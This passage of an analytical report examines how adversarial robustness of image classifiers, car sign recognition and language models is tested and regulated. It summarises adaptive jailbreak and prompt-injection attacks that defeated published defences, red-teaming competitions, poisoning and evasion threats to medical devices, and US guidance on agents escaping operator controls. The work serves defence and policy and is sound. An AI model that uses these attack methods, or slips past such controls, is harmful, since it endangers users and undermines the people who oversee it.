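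RobustBench deals with the problem partly by accepting only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and don't run an optimisation loop on each image. This rules out the best-known ways of making AutoAttack unreliable. Its maintainers write that adaptive evaluations are very time-consuming and "cannot be standardized", which complicates the drafting of a legal test. AutoAttack produces nearly the same result in any laboratory but can miss a weakness peculiar to one defence. An adaptive attack is more likely to find the weakness, but the result depends on who does the work and how long they spend on it.

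### Certified robustness through noise

A certificate, by contrast, gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which no attack can breach. The small network in the table has a certificate, in which its developers proved a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%. AutoAttack reduces the measured figure to 32.64%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.4 points, which is unusually precise for this field. However, the network also mislabels more than half of all unaltered images.

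Randomised smoothing, which takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of an image, also works with large, accurate networks. The noise follows a bell curve of width σ. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) showed that this method can turn any classifier into a "smoothed" one with a robustness guarantee.

The guarantee takes the form of a radius around the image. In the version in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it is

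R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers under noise. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left.

The second probability can't exceed 1 − p₁, since all the probabilities add up to 1. One can therefore simplify the formula, as in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020), by putting 1 − p in its place, at the price of a slightly smaller radius. The bell curve is symmetrical, so Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), and the result is

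R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is a lower bound on the probability of the top answer. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and R is about 1.16. If p were only 0.9, the radius would shrink to 0.64, and at 0.5 it would be zero.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the tester estimates it by sampling. Suppose the classifier gives the same answer for 688 noisy copies in a row. If p were below 0.99, this would happen less than once in a thousand attempts, so the tester can claim p ≥ 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. This takes a lot of computing, since testing every frame from a car camera that records 20 frames a second would require nearly 14,000 classifications a second.

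Within the certified radius, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer no matter what the attacker knows or how long they work, apart from that small statistical uncertainty, so an adaptive attack can't lower the bound. But the answer can still be wrong. If the classifier reads a stop sign as a speed limit, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake throughout the radius. The guarantee also applies to only one image at a time, and to the smoothed classifier, not the original network inside it.

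The radius R is measured in L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each color value on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an R of 1.16 allows a change of about 5 steps out of 255 in every value. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows less than one step. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee.

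More noise would give a larger radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify. The shape of the guaranteed region is also limited. If one knows only how the classifier's answers are distributed under this noise, the region one can prove is exactly a ball in L2 distance. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes and to shrink the image before adding noise, along with a series of negative results about the method.

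### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series asks for

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1, a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), gives background on existing methods and groups them as statistical, formal or empirical. CEN and CENELEC have adopted it in Europe, but a technical report contains no requirements that a product could pass or fail.

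Statistical methods run the network on many inputs and measure its performance. A third part of the ISO/IEC standard, still a draft when its vote closed, covers how to select, apply and manage these methods. In it, ISO/IEC argue that real-world inputs are too varied to test exhaustively and that statistical methods can explore them more widely than formal methods can. The draft's phrase "locally varying conditions" fits fog or a dirty lens better than an attacker. Mądry and colleagues found that inputs reached by the PGD attack have a far higher loss than random inputs within the same perturbation limit, so a tester who sampled only random variations would overestimate a model's resistance to attack.

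Formal methods try to prove a property, for instance that no change to an image within a given limit alters the model's label. Part 2, from ISO/IEC (2023), explains how to choose and use them. These methods can produce a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion, so a standard that required a proof would have to specify what happens to a product when the result is inconclusive.

The table of contents of Part 1 divides empirical methods into field trials, testing after the fact and benchmarking. A test drive past a doctored road sign would be a field trial, and RobustBench is a benchmark.

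Under the series, an organisation states a robustness goal and tests the system against it with a suitable method. The organisation chooses the goal, and therefore the pass mark. For images, a sensible goal depends on the product, because a faint change that is harmless in a holiday photograph may matter in a medical scan.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Attackers on the road can put stickers on a sign or set up a fake one, but they can't adjust every pixel in the car's camera image. The sign also has to fool the system from many distances and angles. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* described what it called the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recognition system. For years afterwards, most researchers tested such attacks on academic models, or on one car at most.

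Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024 for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at a security conference in 2025. They don't identify the cars, but all four come from a list of five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both.

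The team tested hiding attacks, in which stickers are meant to make the car overlook a sign. They rebuilt three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and developed each on two publicly available models. They then tried the results on the cars, whose software they couldn't inspect. The different attacks, models, signs and cars made 30 combinations. The team drove each combination three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

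The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks carried over to other academic models.

The laboratory figures also did not predict which attack would work. FTE, which had the highest published success rate (89.8%), failed on every car, while RP2, which had the lowest (18.9%), hid a stop sign from one car in all three runs. The second success, with SIB, was against the same car's stop sign recognition. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

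The researchers think part of the explanation is a design they call spatial memorisation. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory. Against such a car, a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, because the car can store the sign after a single detection.

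Suppose an approaching car has five independent chances to recognise a sign, and stickers hide it half the time. The attack succeeds only if the stickers work all five times, a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%, although a conventional evaluation would report 50%. A fake sign with the same success rate per chance needs to fool the car only once, so its probability of success is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. When Wang and colleagues applied a formula of this kind to attacks on academic models, RP2's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. SIB's fake signs reached an estimated 87.6%. The team didn't try fake signs on the cars, so the low overall figure doesn't cover what may be the easier attack.

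Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't fit the results for individual cars well. The only car without memorisation resisted all six attack combinations, so the one car that was fooled by any attack did have it. Differences between the cars' software and the public models may matter just as much, but only the manufacturers can check.

The 6.67% may also understate the danger. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, but less than 4 at 30 miles per hour. If the car has one chance per second to detect the sign, and the stickers hide it 90% of the time, the attack succeeds about 10% of the time at the slower speed and about two-thirds of the time at the faster one. The team also ran each combination only three times, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. Finally, the team used attacks that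 others had designed for other models, whereas a determined attacker could buy the same car and refine the stickers until they worked.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high, because they count every car sold by five brands but tested only one car model from each of four brands. Still, the study is much broader than any before it, and it gives good evidence that an attack's success rate on an academic model doesn't carry over to a car.

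### UN Regulation 155 and ISO/PAS 8800

The AI Act leaves cars to vehicle law, where the main cybersecurity text is UN Regulation 155. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system, and then an approval for each type of vehicle. Before a vehicle type is approved, the manufacturer must assess the risks to it, protect it against them and test the protections sufficiently. It must also show how it manages risks from its suppliers. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, tests a sample vehicle to verify that the documented measures are in place.

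The regulation's annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, mostly to servers, communication channels, software updates, external connections and stored data. Putting a sticker on a road sign doesn't compromise any of these. Manufacturers must also consider other relevant risks, so a strict authority could ask about doctored signs, but the regulation sets no threshold for them, such as an attack budget or a tolerable success rate. The United States doesn't apply the regulation, so the cars in the study didn't need approval under it for the American market.

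ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard, and it is voluntary. Manufacturers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, check the quality of the training data, design the rest of the vehicle to contain failures, and assemble the evidence into an argument that the system is safe. That argument can cover robustness, but the specification sets no minimum robust accuracy and leaves numerical targets to the manufacturer.

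Both documents set process requirements, so a car that misses a stop sign with adversarial stickers on it could still satisfy either one if the manufacturer had assessed the risk and the authority or assessor accepted its reasoning.

### Could a laboratory bound become a legal pass mark?

A regulator could require sign recognition models to reach a robust accuracy of 60% at a budget of 4/255, under AutoAttack and on a public set of sign images. Anyone with access to the model could check the result, and the provider couldn't choose a weak attack or a lenient threshold, which the acceptance criteria of the draft standard prEN 18282 may yet allow. Vehicle law already accepts artificial tests. No real accident looks exactly like a crash into a standard barrier at a fixed speed, but such tests still rule out dangerous designs. An undefended model scores about zero under AutoAttack, so even a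 modest threshold would force manufacturers to defend their models.

The crash test analogy holds only if a better score in the test means a safer car on the road. For sign recognition there is little evidence of this. The laboratory budget covers faint changes to the whole picture, while real attackers use stickers, and the road results didn't follow the laboratory ranking of the attacks. (Wang and colleagues compared attacks, not defended and undefended models, so it remains possible that adversarial training would help a car.)

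A threshold could also make cars less safe on ordinary days. If a share q of all images is under attack, a defended model makes fewer mistakes than an ordinary one only when q is large enough. With the CIFAR-10 figures of 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy for the defended model, and 99.50% and zero for the best ordinary one, the two break even when

(1 − q) × 5.82 = q × 73.71,

which gives q of about 7%. Against the weaker ordinary model in RobustBench's table, the figure is about 1.5%. Nobody suggests that attackers have doctored one road sign in 70. The calculation treats all mistakes as equal, however, and an attacker would pick the stop sign at the most dangerous junction. How much weight the law should give to rare but deliberate harm is a political choice that no benchmark can settle.

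A model approved for scoring 75% may score 73% after somebody finds a better attack, and lawmakers would have to decide what happens to the cars already on the road. A certified radius avoids this problem because no later attack can reduce it, but the radius is so small that altering a single pixel can exceed it.

On this evidence, a laboratory bound helps developers compare models and expose defences that don't work, but it is a poor basis for approving a car. A better criterion would be how often the whole car fails to respond to a doctored sign at normal speed, in tests where the tester may study the same model beforehand and must include fake signs. An approval authority could afford such tests, though most universities could not. To show with 95% confidence that a given attack succeeds less than 5% of the time, the car would have to pass 59 runs in a row.

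## Testing language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection

In tests of image classifiers, researchers agree on how much the attacker may change an image, a computer can check whether the label is wrong, and an image counts as a failure if any attempt on it succeeds. Tests of chatbots and of AI agents (language models that also use tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system) generally lack all three features. No language model developer can therefore report a figure like "74% robust accuracy at 8/255".

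### Why the image method does not transfer

The budget ε makes sense for images because a small enough change leaves the picture looking the same to a person. Text has no comparable measure. Adding the word "no" to a radiology report can reverse a finding, while a user can rewrite a forbidden request as a page of fiction without changing what it asks for. In a jailbreak, the attacker doesn't have to stay close to any original input. Without an agreed set of permitted changes, a tester can't measure robust accuracy or certify a bound on it.

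Searching for attacks is also harder. PGD relies on small steps, but text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words) with nothing in between. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known gradient-based method that takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a 20-token suffix. Algorithms that need little compute find adversarial examples for image models far better than people do, but skilled people working by trial and error routinely outperform algorithms at attacking language models. A standard therefore can't yet prescribe a text equivalent of AutoAttack.

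Then someone has to decide whether the attack worked. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not always reproduce other researchers' published success rates, partly because studies define success differently. Some count any answer without an explicit refusal, some require a serious attempt to answer, and some require a response that fulfils the harmful request. A long but useless answer would count as a success under the first definition but not the third. Prompt injection is easier to score when an agent takes an action, since the tester can check whether it sent the email. The hospital tool only writes text, so a tester would have to judge whether a summary had left out something important.

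Robust accuracy already accounts for retries, but studies of language models often report the share of individual attempts that succeed. That figure makes the developer's model look much better than it should, because an attacker who fails can usually try a different prompt.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically tested with fixed lists of old attack prompts, or with generic automated attacks that used little computing power.

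The team used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly proposes texts, scores the system's responses and uses the most promising texts to write better ones. One version used gradients. In another, a language model wrote the attacks and learned from a reward for those that worked. In a third, an evolutionary search, a language model altered the best attacks so far. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method that seemed most likely to succeed, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

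| Approach | Defences | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers around the input | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, 96% |
| A separate model that filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
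| A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 95% for MELON |

Results for three of these defences depended heavily on the choice of attacker. AgentDojo, a public test environment for agents, comes with a fixed set of attacks. Those attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2% against their defence. In the same environment, the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each of the three.

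Hiding the design of a defence helped only a little. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless dummy task and compares its actions in the two runs. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

On a selected subset of scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded every time. This comparison favours the humans because it sets hundreds of people against one algorithm, but a real product worth attacking may also face hundreds of people.

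Nasr and colleagues used a severe threat model, in which the attacker had plenty of computing power and the search attack could use the filters' confidence scores, which a vendor could hide. They also kept each defence's own test conditions where they could, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defences. They still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because filters are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. A certification scheme that relied on a fixed list of known attacks would probably have passed most of these defences.

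### Public competitions on AI agents

Defences from research papers may be weaker than those that large companies build into their own models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a test of such models by Gray Swan AI, a company that runs security competitions. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models, some of them unreleased. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the competition.

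In each of the 44 scenarios, an agent had a set of simulated tools and a policy to follow, and the participant tried to make it violate the policy in a specified way, such as by revealing another patient's medical records. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they saw at once whether an attempt had worked. An automated judge made the initial decision, and human experts settled appeals.

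Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The paper gives an average success rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts. It also gives a rate of 100% because participants got every model to commit every type of violation they tried on it. A vendor could report any of these three figures, so a standard that limits the "attack success rate" has to specify the denominator.

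A company that tests its agent only with attacks typed into the chat would miss most of the danger. Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The gap was widest for forbidden actions such as unauthorised payments, where the success rates were 36.8% for indirect injections and 4.2% for direct attacks.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. A single query caused a violation for 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested, depending on the model. With ten queries, this rose to nearly 100% for most models. These figures don't show how often a beginner would succeed, because the organisers had picked attacks that already worked on some model. Attacks carried over between models, especially from the more robust models to the less robust ones, so a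 single attack could hit many companies that use different suppliers. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up with newer models that covers agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. In 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2%. This is close to the earlier 3.4%, but the comparison can't show whether models have improved, because the participants, models and scenarios were different, and all the attacks in the follow-up were indirect and had to escape the user's notice.

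Ahmad and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise every quarter to keep the attacks up to date, although this makes scores hard to compare from one round to the next. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan had held further rounds up to August 2026, with the British and American government institutes as partners. The scenarios concentrate on harm that the user can't undo, such as deleted data, leaked private information and unintended payments.

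### MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark

Buyers who want to compare models need a more repeatable test. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has built one on top of AILuminate, its existing safety benchmark. The test takes 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy. It sends each request to a model plainly and then again in a form altered by known jailbreak techniques. The result is the "resilience gap":

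resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack.

Maple and colleagues ran version 1.0 on eight open-weight models, including 2026 releases such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. For requests about violent crime, the share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, so a model can be very good at refusing an obvious request and still answer it unsafely when it is disguised. Role-play and templates were the most effective attacks, succeeding 35.7% of the time on average, while encoding tricks and small wording changes succeeded at most 14.9% of the time.

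The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. Three of the five larger ones had a negative gap, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. These three may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the altered requests, which would make them look safe for the wrong reason. The automated judge may also have failed to decode some answers. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. The average gap was 19.8 points in version 0.5, but the drop since then doesn't show progress because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

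The judge is a weak point. It consists of several language models, which assess whether a response presents harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. Compared with human labels on 859 responses, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If those error rates applied to the whole benchmark, and t was the true share of unsafe responses, the measured share would be

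0.836t + 0.379(1 − t),

which is at least 37.9% even if every response is safe. The benchmark measured 18.65%, so the judge must have made far fewer false alarms there than on the labelled sample. A possible reason is that the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Whatever the reason, nobody can use the published error rates to correct the scores. Maple and colleagues themselves warn against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise, though they consider the judge stable enough to compare models.

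Most of the grades are comparative too. "Very Good" means at most half the unsafe-response rate of a reference model. This helps a buyer choose between two models, but a hospital needs to know how often its tool will fail, and half the rate of a poor model may still be too high. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute limit on the unsafe-response rate, set at 0.1%.

MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them. It doesn't test tool-using agents or conversations of more than one turn, and it doesn't adapt the attacks to each model. A high score therefore shows only that a model can handle known single-turn attacks when it isn't using tools, though a low score is still a reason to worry.

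### The statistics of a pass mark

Suppose a regulator requires that no more than 1% of attempted attacks on a system succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, which meets the limit, an attacker has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To keep that chance below 5%, the regulator would have to set the limit at about 0.05% per attempt.

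Such a low rate is hard to verify. If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when n = 300 and p is just under 1%. Observing no failures in 300 trials therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the attack success rate is below about 1%. A rate just below that would again give the attacker a more than 60% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If the judge misses 16.4% of successful attacks, as the MLCommons judge did on the labelled sample, the bound rises to about 1.2%. Confirming a rate of 0.05% would take more than 5,800 trials without a successful attack.

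MLCommons' top grade, "Excellent", is supposed to mean that a model responds unsafely to at most 0.1% of requests. A model qualifies for this grade on the plain-request part of the test if it responds safely to all 264 requests. Even if those requests were a random sample, which they aren't, 264 safe responses would only show that the unsafe rate is below about 1.1%. It would take about 3,000 safe responses to support the 0.1% figure.

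These calculations assume that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success. An adaptive attacker learns from failure, so later attempts are more likely to work. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success within 36 attempts and a 99.8% chance within 100.

An average success rate can also describe very different situations. A 1% rate might mean that each of 100 prompts works once in 100 tries, or that one prompt always works and the other 99 never do. In the second case, an attacker who keeps repeating one of the 99 will never succeed, so the 63% is too high. But anyone who learns the working prompt will succeed on the first attempt, against every customer that uses the same system.

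The most serious problem is that the trials only measure the kinds of attack that the tester tried. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran experiments on agent hijacking, a type of indirect prompt injection. According to the AI software company Weights & Biases, the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted older attacks fairly well. New attacks developed with the UK institute raised the measured success rate from 11% to 81%. More trials with the old attacks would have made the 11% estimate more precise without revealing that other attacks succeeded far more often. CAISI concluded that evaluations need to be adaptive.

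A useful pass mark would therefore have to specify how much effort attackers may spend as well as how many attacks may succeed. It could require that five skilled testers who know the defences find no working attack in two weeks, though the result would depend on the testers, as it does with image defences.

### What the NCSC and NIST recommend

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post on the blog of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues against waiting for a complete fix. The post compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a command in SQL, a language for querying databases, into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the field's contents as a command.

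A language model does not separate instructions from data, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated as SQL injection can be. Training a model to prioritize its real instructions, or marking which text is data, only makes an attack less likely. He warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and against filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase.

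Like NIST in its taxonomy, David C recommends treating the model as an untrusted part of the system. Ordinary software, which follows fixed rules, should restrict what the model can do. He takes from an online discussion the rule of thumb that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to tools that its owner wouldn't let a stranger use. Developers should also log failed tool calls, because an attacker may need several attempts. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology for the job if the remaining risk is too high.

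His argument is about today's language models, so it might not apply to a different design. But it is consistent with the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, in which markers, extra training and filters all failed against adaptive attackers.

NIST is working on more detailed guidance, but slowly. Its control overlays adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security and privacy controls, to particular uses of AI. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed uses: language model assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. ("Super intelligence" has been the US government's official term for AI since an executive order of September 2026.) NIST published the concept paper in August 2025 and planned to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In late October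 2026, the page offered only an annotated outline for predictive systems, from January. NIST had not yet published drafts of the overlays for assistants and agents, where prompt injection matters most. Organisations will be free to choose which of the suggestions they adopt.

CAISI's work on agents is also at an early stage. In January 2026 it asked companies and researchers how to secure agents and measure their security, as NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* explains. The answers were to inform voluntary guidelines. In February it started an initiative that prioritizes industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

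Its most concrete product so far covers a related problem. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the definition covers only "uninstructed" actions. If an agent leaks data because of a prompt injection, the agencies treat the action as instructed by the attacker, so it doesn't count as a control incident. A company could follow the definition exactly and leave the leak out of its control-incident records. The recommended precautions would still help, because they include minimal access rights, strict lists of permitted network connections and a way to shut agents down quickly.

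On 27 October, another NIST team published ten principles for managing AI agents' identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that each agent should have its own identity, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST writes that "guardrails alone are insufficient", and acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully satisfy every principle.

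### A numerical threshold or a limit on the damage

Article 55 of the AI Act requires adversarial testing of the largest models but sets no maximum attack success rate. Such a limit would keep the worst products off the market and give vendors a reason to fix weaknesses that they now only have to document. But meeting it would be weak evidence of safety, because the measured rate depends on which attacks are used, how success is judged, and what is counted in the denominator. A new attack can also make the result obsolete within weeks.

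Limits on what a compromised model can do are much easier to verify. Suppose an assistant may pay invoices only to approved suppliers and only up to €500, and separate software enforces both rules. A tester can take the model's place, send every kind of payment order it could send, and check that the software blocks the forbidden ones. The tester doesn't need to invent any prompt injections, and the result remains valid when someone discovers a new one. A regulator could require that the system make no payment outside the limits, even when an attacker controls the model.

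But restrictions make an agent less useful. An assistant with only a stranger's privileges must ask its owner before booking a meeting the stranger proposes, and owners who have to approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. An attacker can also cause harm within the rules, for instance by getting the assistant to pay an approved supplier €499 for nothing.

The regulator should first require limits on the actions a system can take, then use adaptive testing to find out what an attacker can still do within them. Limits work less well for text, because restricting a chatbot's access to tools doesn't stop it from explaining how to commit a crime. The hospital tool has the same problem, since it can leave a tumour out of a summary without any special permissions. The only dependable safeguard is for a doctor to read the full report, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

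## Medical devices under the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices of moderate or high risk before they are sold. It can therefore ask for evidence that suits each device, whereas a general law like the AI Act has to cover thousands of different systems with the same wording.

Congress excluded from the FDA's authority certain programs that give recommendations to health professionals, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for them. The maker of the hospital tool might argue that its summaries qualify, since the doctor can open the full report. If the FDA agreed, none of the rules below would apply to the tool.

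Software that marks suspected lung tumours on CT scans is more clearly a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most reached the market through the 510(k) route for moderate-risk devices, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. High-risk devices need full approval based on clinical evidence. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI.

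### Section 524B

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Since 29 March 2023 it has applied to anyone who submits a "cyber device" for review, meaning a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's guidance for manufacturers, counts a device as able to connect to the internet even if its only connection is a USB port reserved for service engineers.

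The maker of the tumour software must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the product goes on sale, including coordinated disclosure, a procedure for receiving reports from outside researchers and telling customers about the flaws. The company must also run processes that give "a reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and it must supply patches. It can patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that it has to justify, but it must patch critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. It must also provide an SBOM that covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software.

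The duty to patch is stronger than a duty to test because the company has to repair the weakness as well as record it. Violating the duty to patch is a prohibited act under federal law. However, it is hard to decide what counts as a vulnerability in a trained model. A company can remove a bug in an image-viewing library by installing a patch, but no patch completely removes an image classifier's weakness to adversarial examples. If that weakness were a "known unacceptable vulnerability", hardly any AI device that reads images could comply. Otherwise, the patching duty would cover the software around the model and largely miss the model. Section 524B leaves this unclear, so the answer depends on how the company and the FDA's reviewers judge the risk to patients.

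### What the reviewers ask for

The FDA reissued its cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, mainly to match a new quality system rule that took effect the day before. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from it has to persuade a reviewer who expects the usual documents.

The first of these is a threat model. The FDA recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay the data on it. For the tumour software, this means someone could change a scan between the scanner and the model, so the company should be able to verify where each scan came from and whether anyone altered it. The threat model should also cover risks from suppliers.

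In the risk assessment that follows, the company rates how easily someone could exploit each weakness rather than how often attacks will happen, because the FDA considers that frequency impossible to calculate from past incidents. The company therefore can't dismiss an attack on an AI model merely because it has never happened. The company proposes its own acceptance criteria and submits them with its scoring method.

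Testing includes malformed inputs, fuzz testing (feeding a program large amounts of random or broken data), scans for known flaws and penetration tests (attempts to break in). The FDA wants to know how independent the penetration testers were, how long they worked and what methods they used. If an outside firm did the work, the manufacturer should submit the original report. These expectations cover much of what the headings of the draft European standard leave open, including some of the resources an attacker is assumed to have.

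The FDA's list of tests includes "robustness" alongside fuzz testing, where it means that the program handles bad input without crashing. Software that misreads a scan altered to fool its model would still pass such a test, because it processes the scan without an error. The list does not mention adversarial examples or poisoning, but it is open-ended, and the guidance applies to devices containing AI.

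The FDA can refuse to clear a device because of weak cybersecurity, which gives the guidance more force than its "non-binding" label suggests. In one example from the guidance, software for a nursing station's alarms lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly identified threat. The FDA would ask for more data and, if the data were inadequate, would probably find that the software was not substantially equivalent to the earlier product.

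The comparison with an earlier product is also weak, because new tumour software adds no risk by comparison if the older software is just as easy to fool with altered scans. The FDA considers new threats in the device's environment, so a reviewer could still object that the threat has changed since the older product came out, but no published pass mark requires the reviewer to object.

### The draft guidance on AI

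In January 2025, the FDA directly addressed attacks on models in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still a draft marked "Not for implementation". The document was on the agency's lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026, but on 1 October 2026 the FDA moved it to the top-priority list for the next twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Blue Goat Cyber, which sells security services to device makers, still described it as a draft on 22 October.

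Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, a law firm's summary, lists the threats in the draft. In the tumour software they might look like this:

| Threat | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Slip altered scans or false labels into the training data |
| Model evasion | Change a patient's scan so that the model misses a tumour |
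| Model inversion | Work out details of the training patients from the model's answers |
| Model theft | Copy the model by sending it many scans and recording the results |
| Performance drift | Shift the data that the model receives so that its accuracy declines |

The draft also mentions data leakage, overfitting and the deliberate introduction of bias. Drift, unlike the others, usually has innocent causes. For example, a model can become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating older patients. A company that monitors accuracy will notice the decline but may have trouble telling whether an attacker caused it. Monitoring is also nearly useless against an attacker who alters one patient's scan, because a single error barely changes average accuracy.

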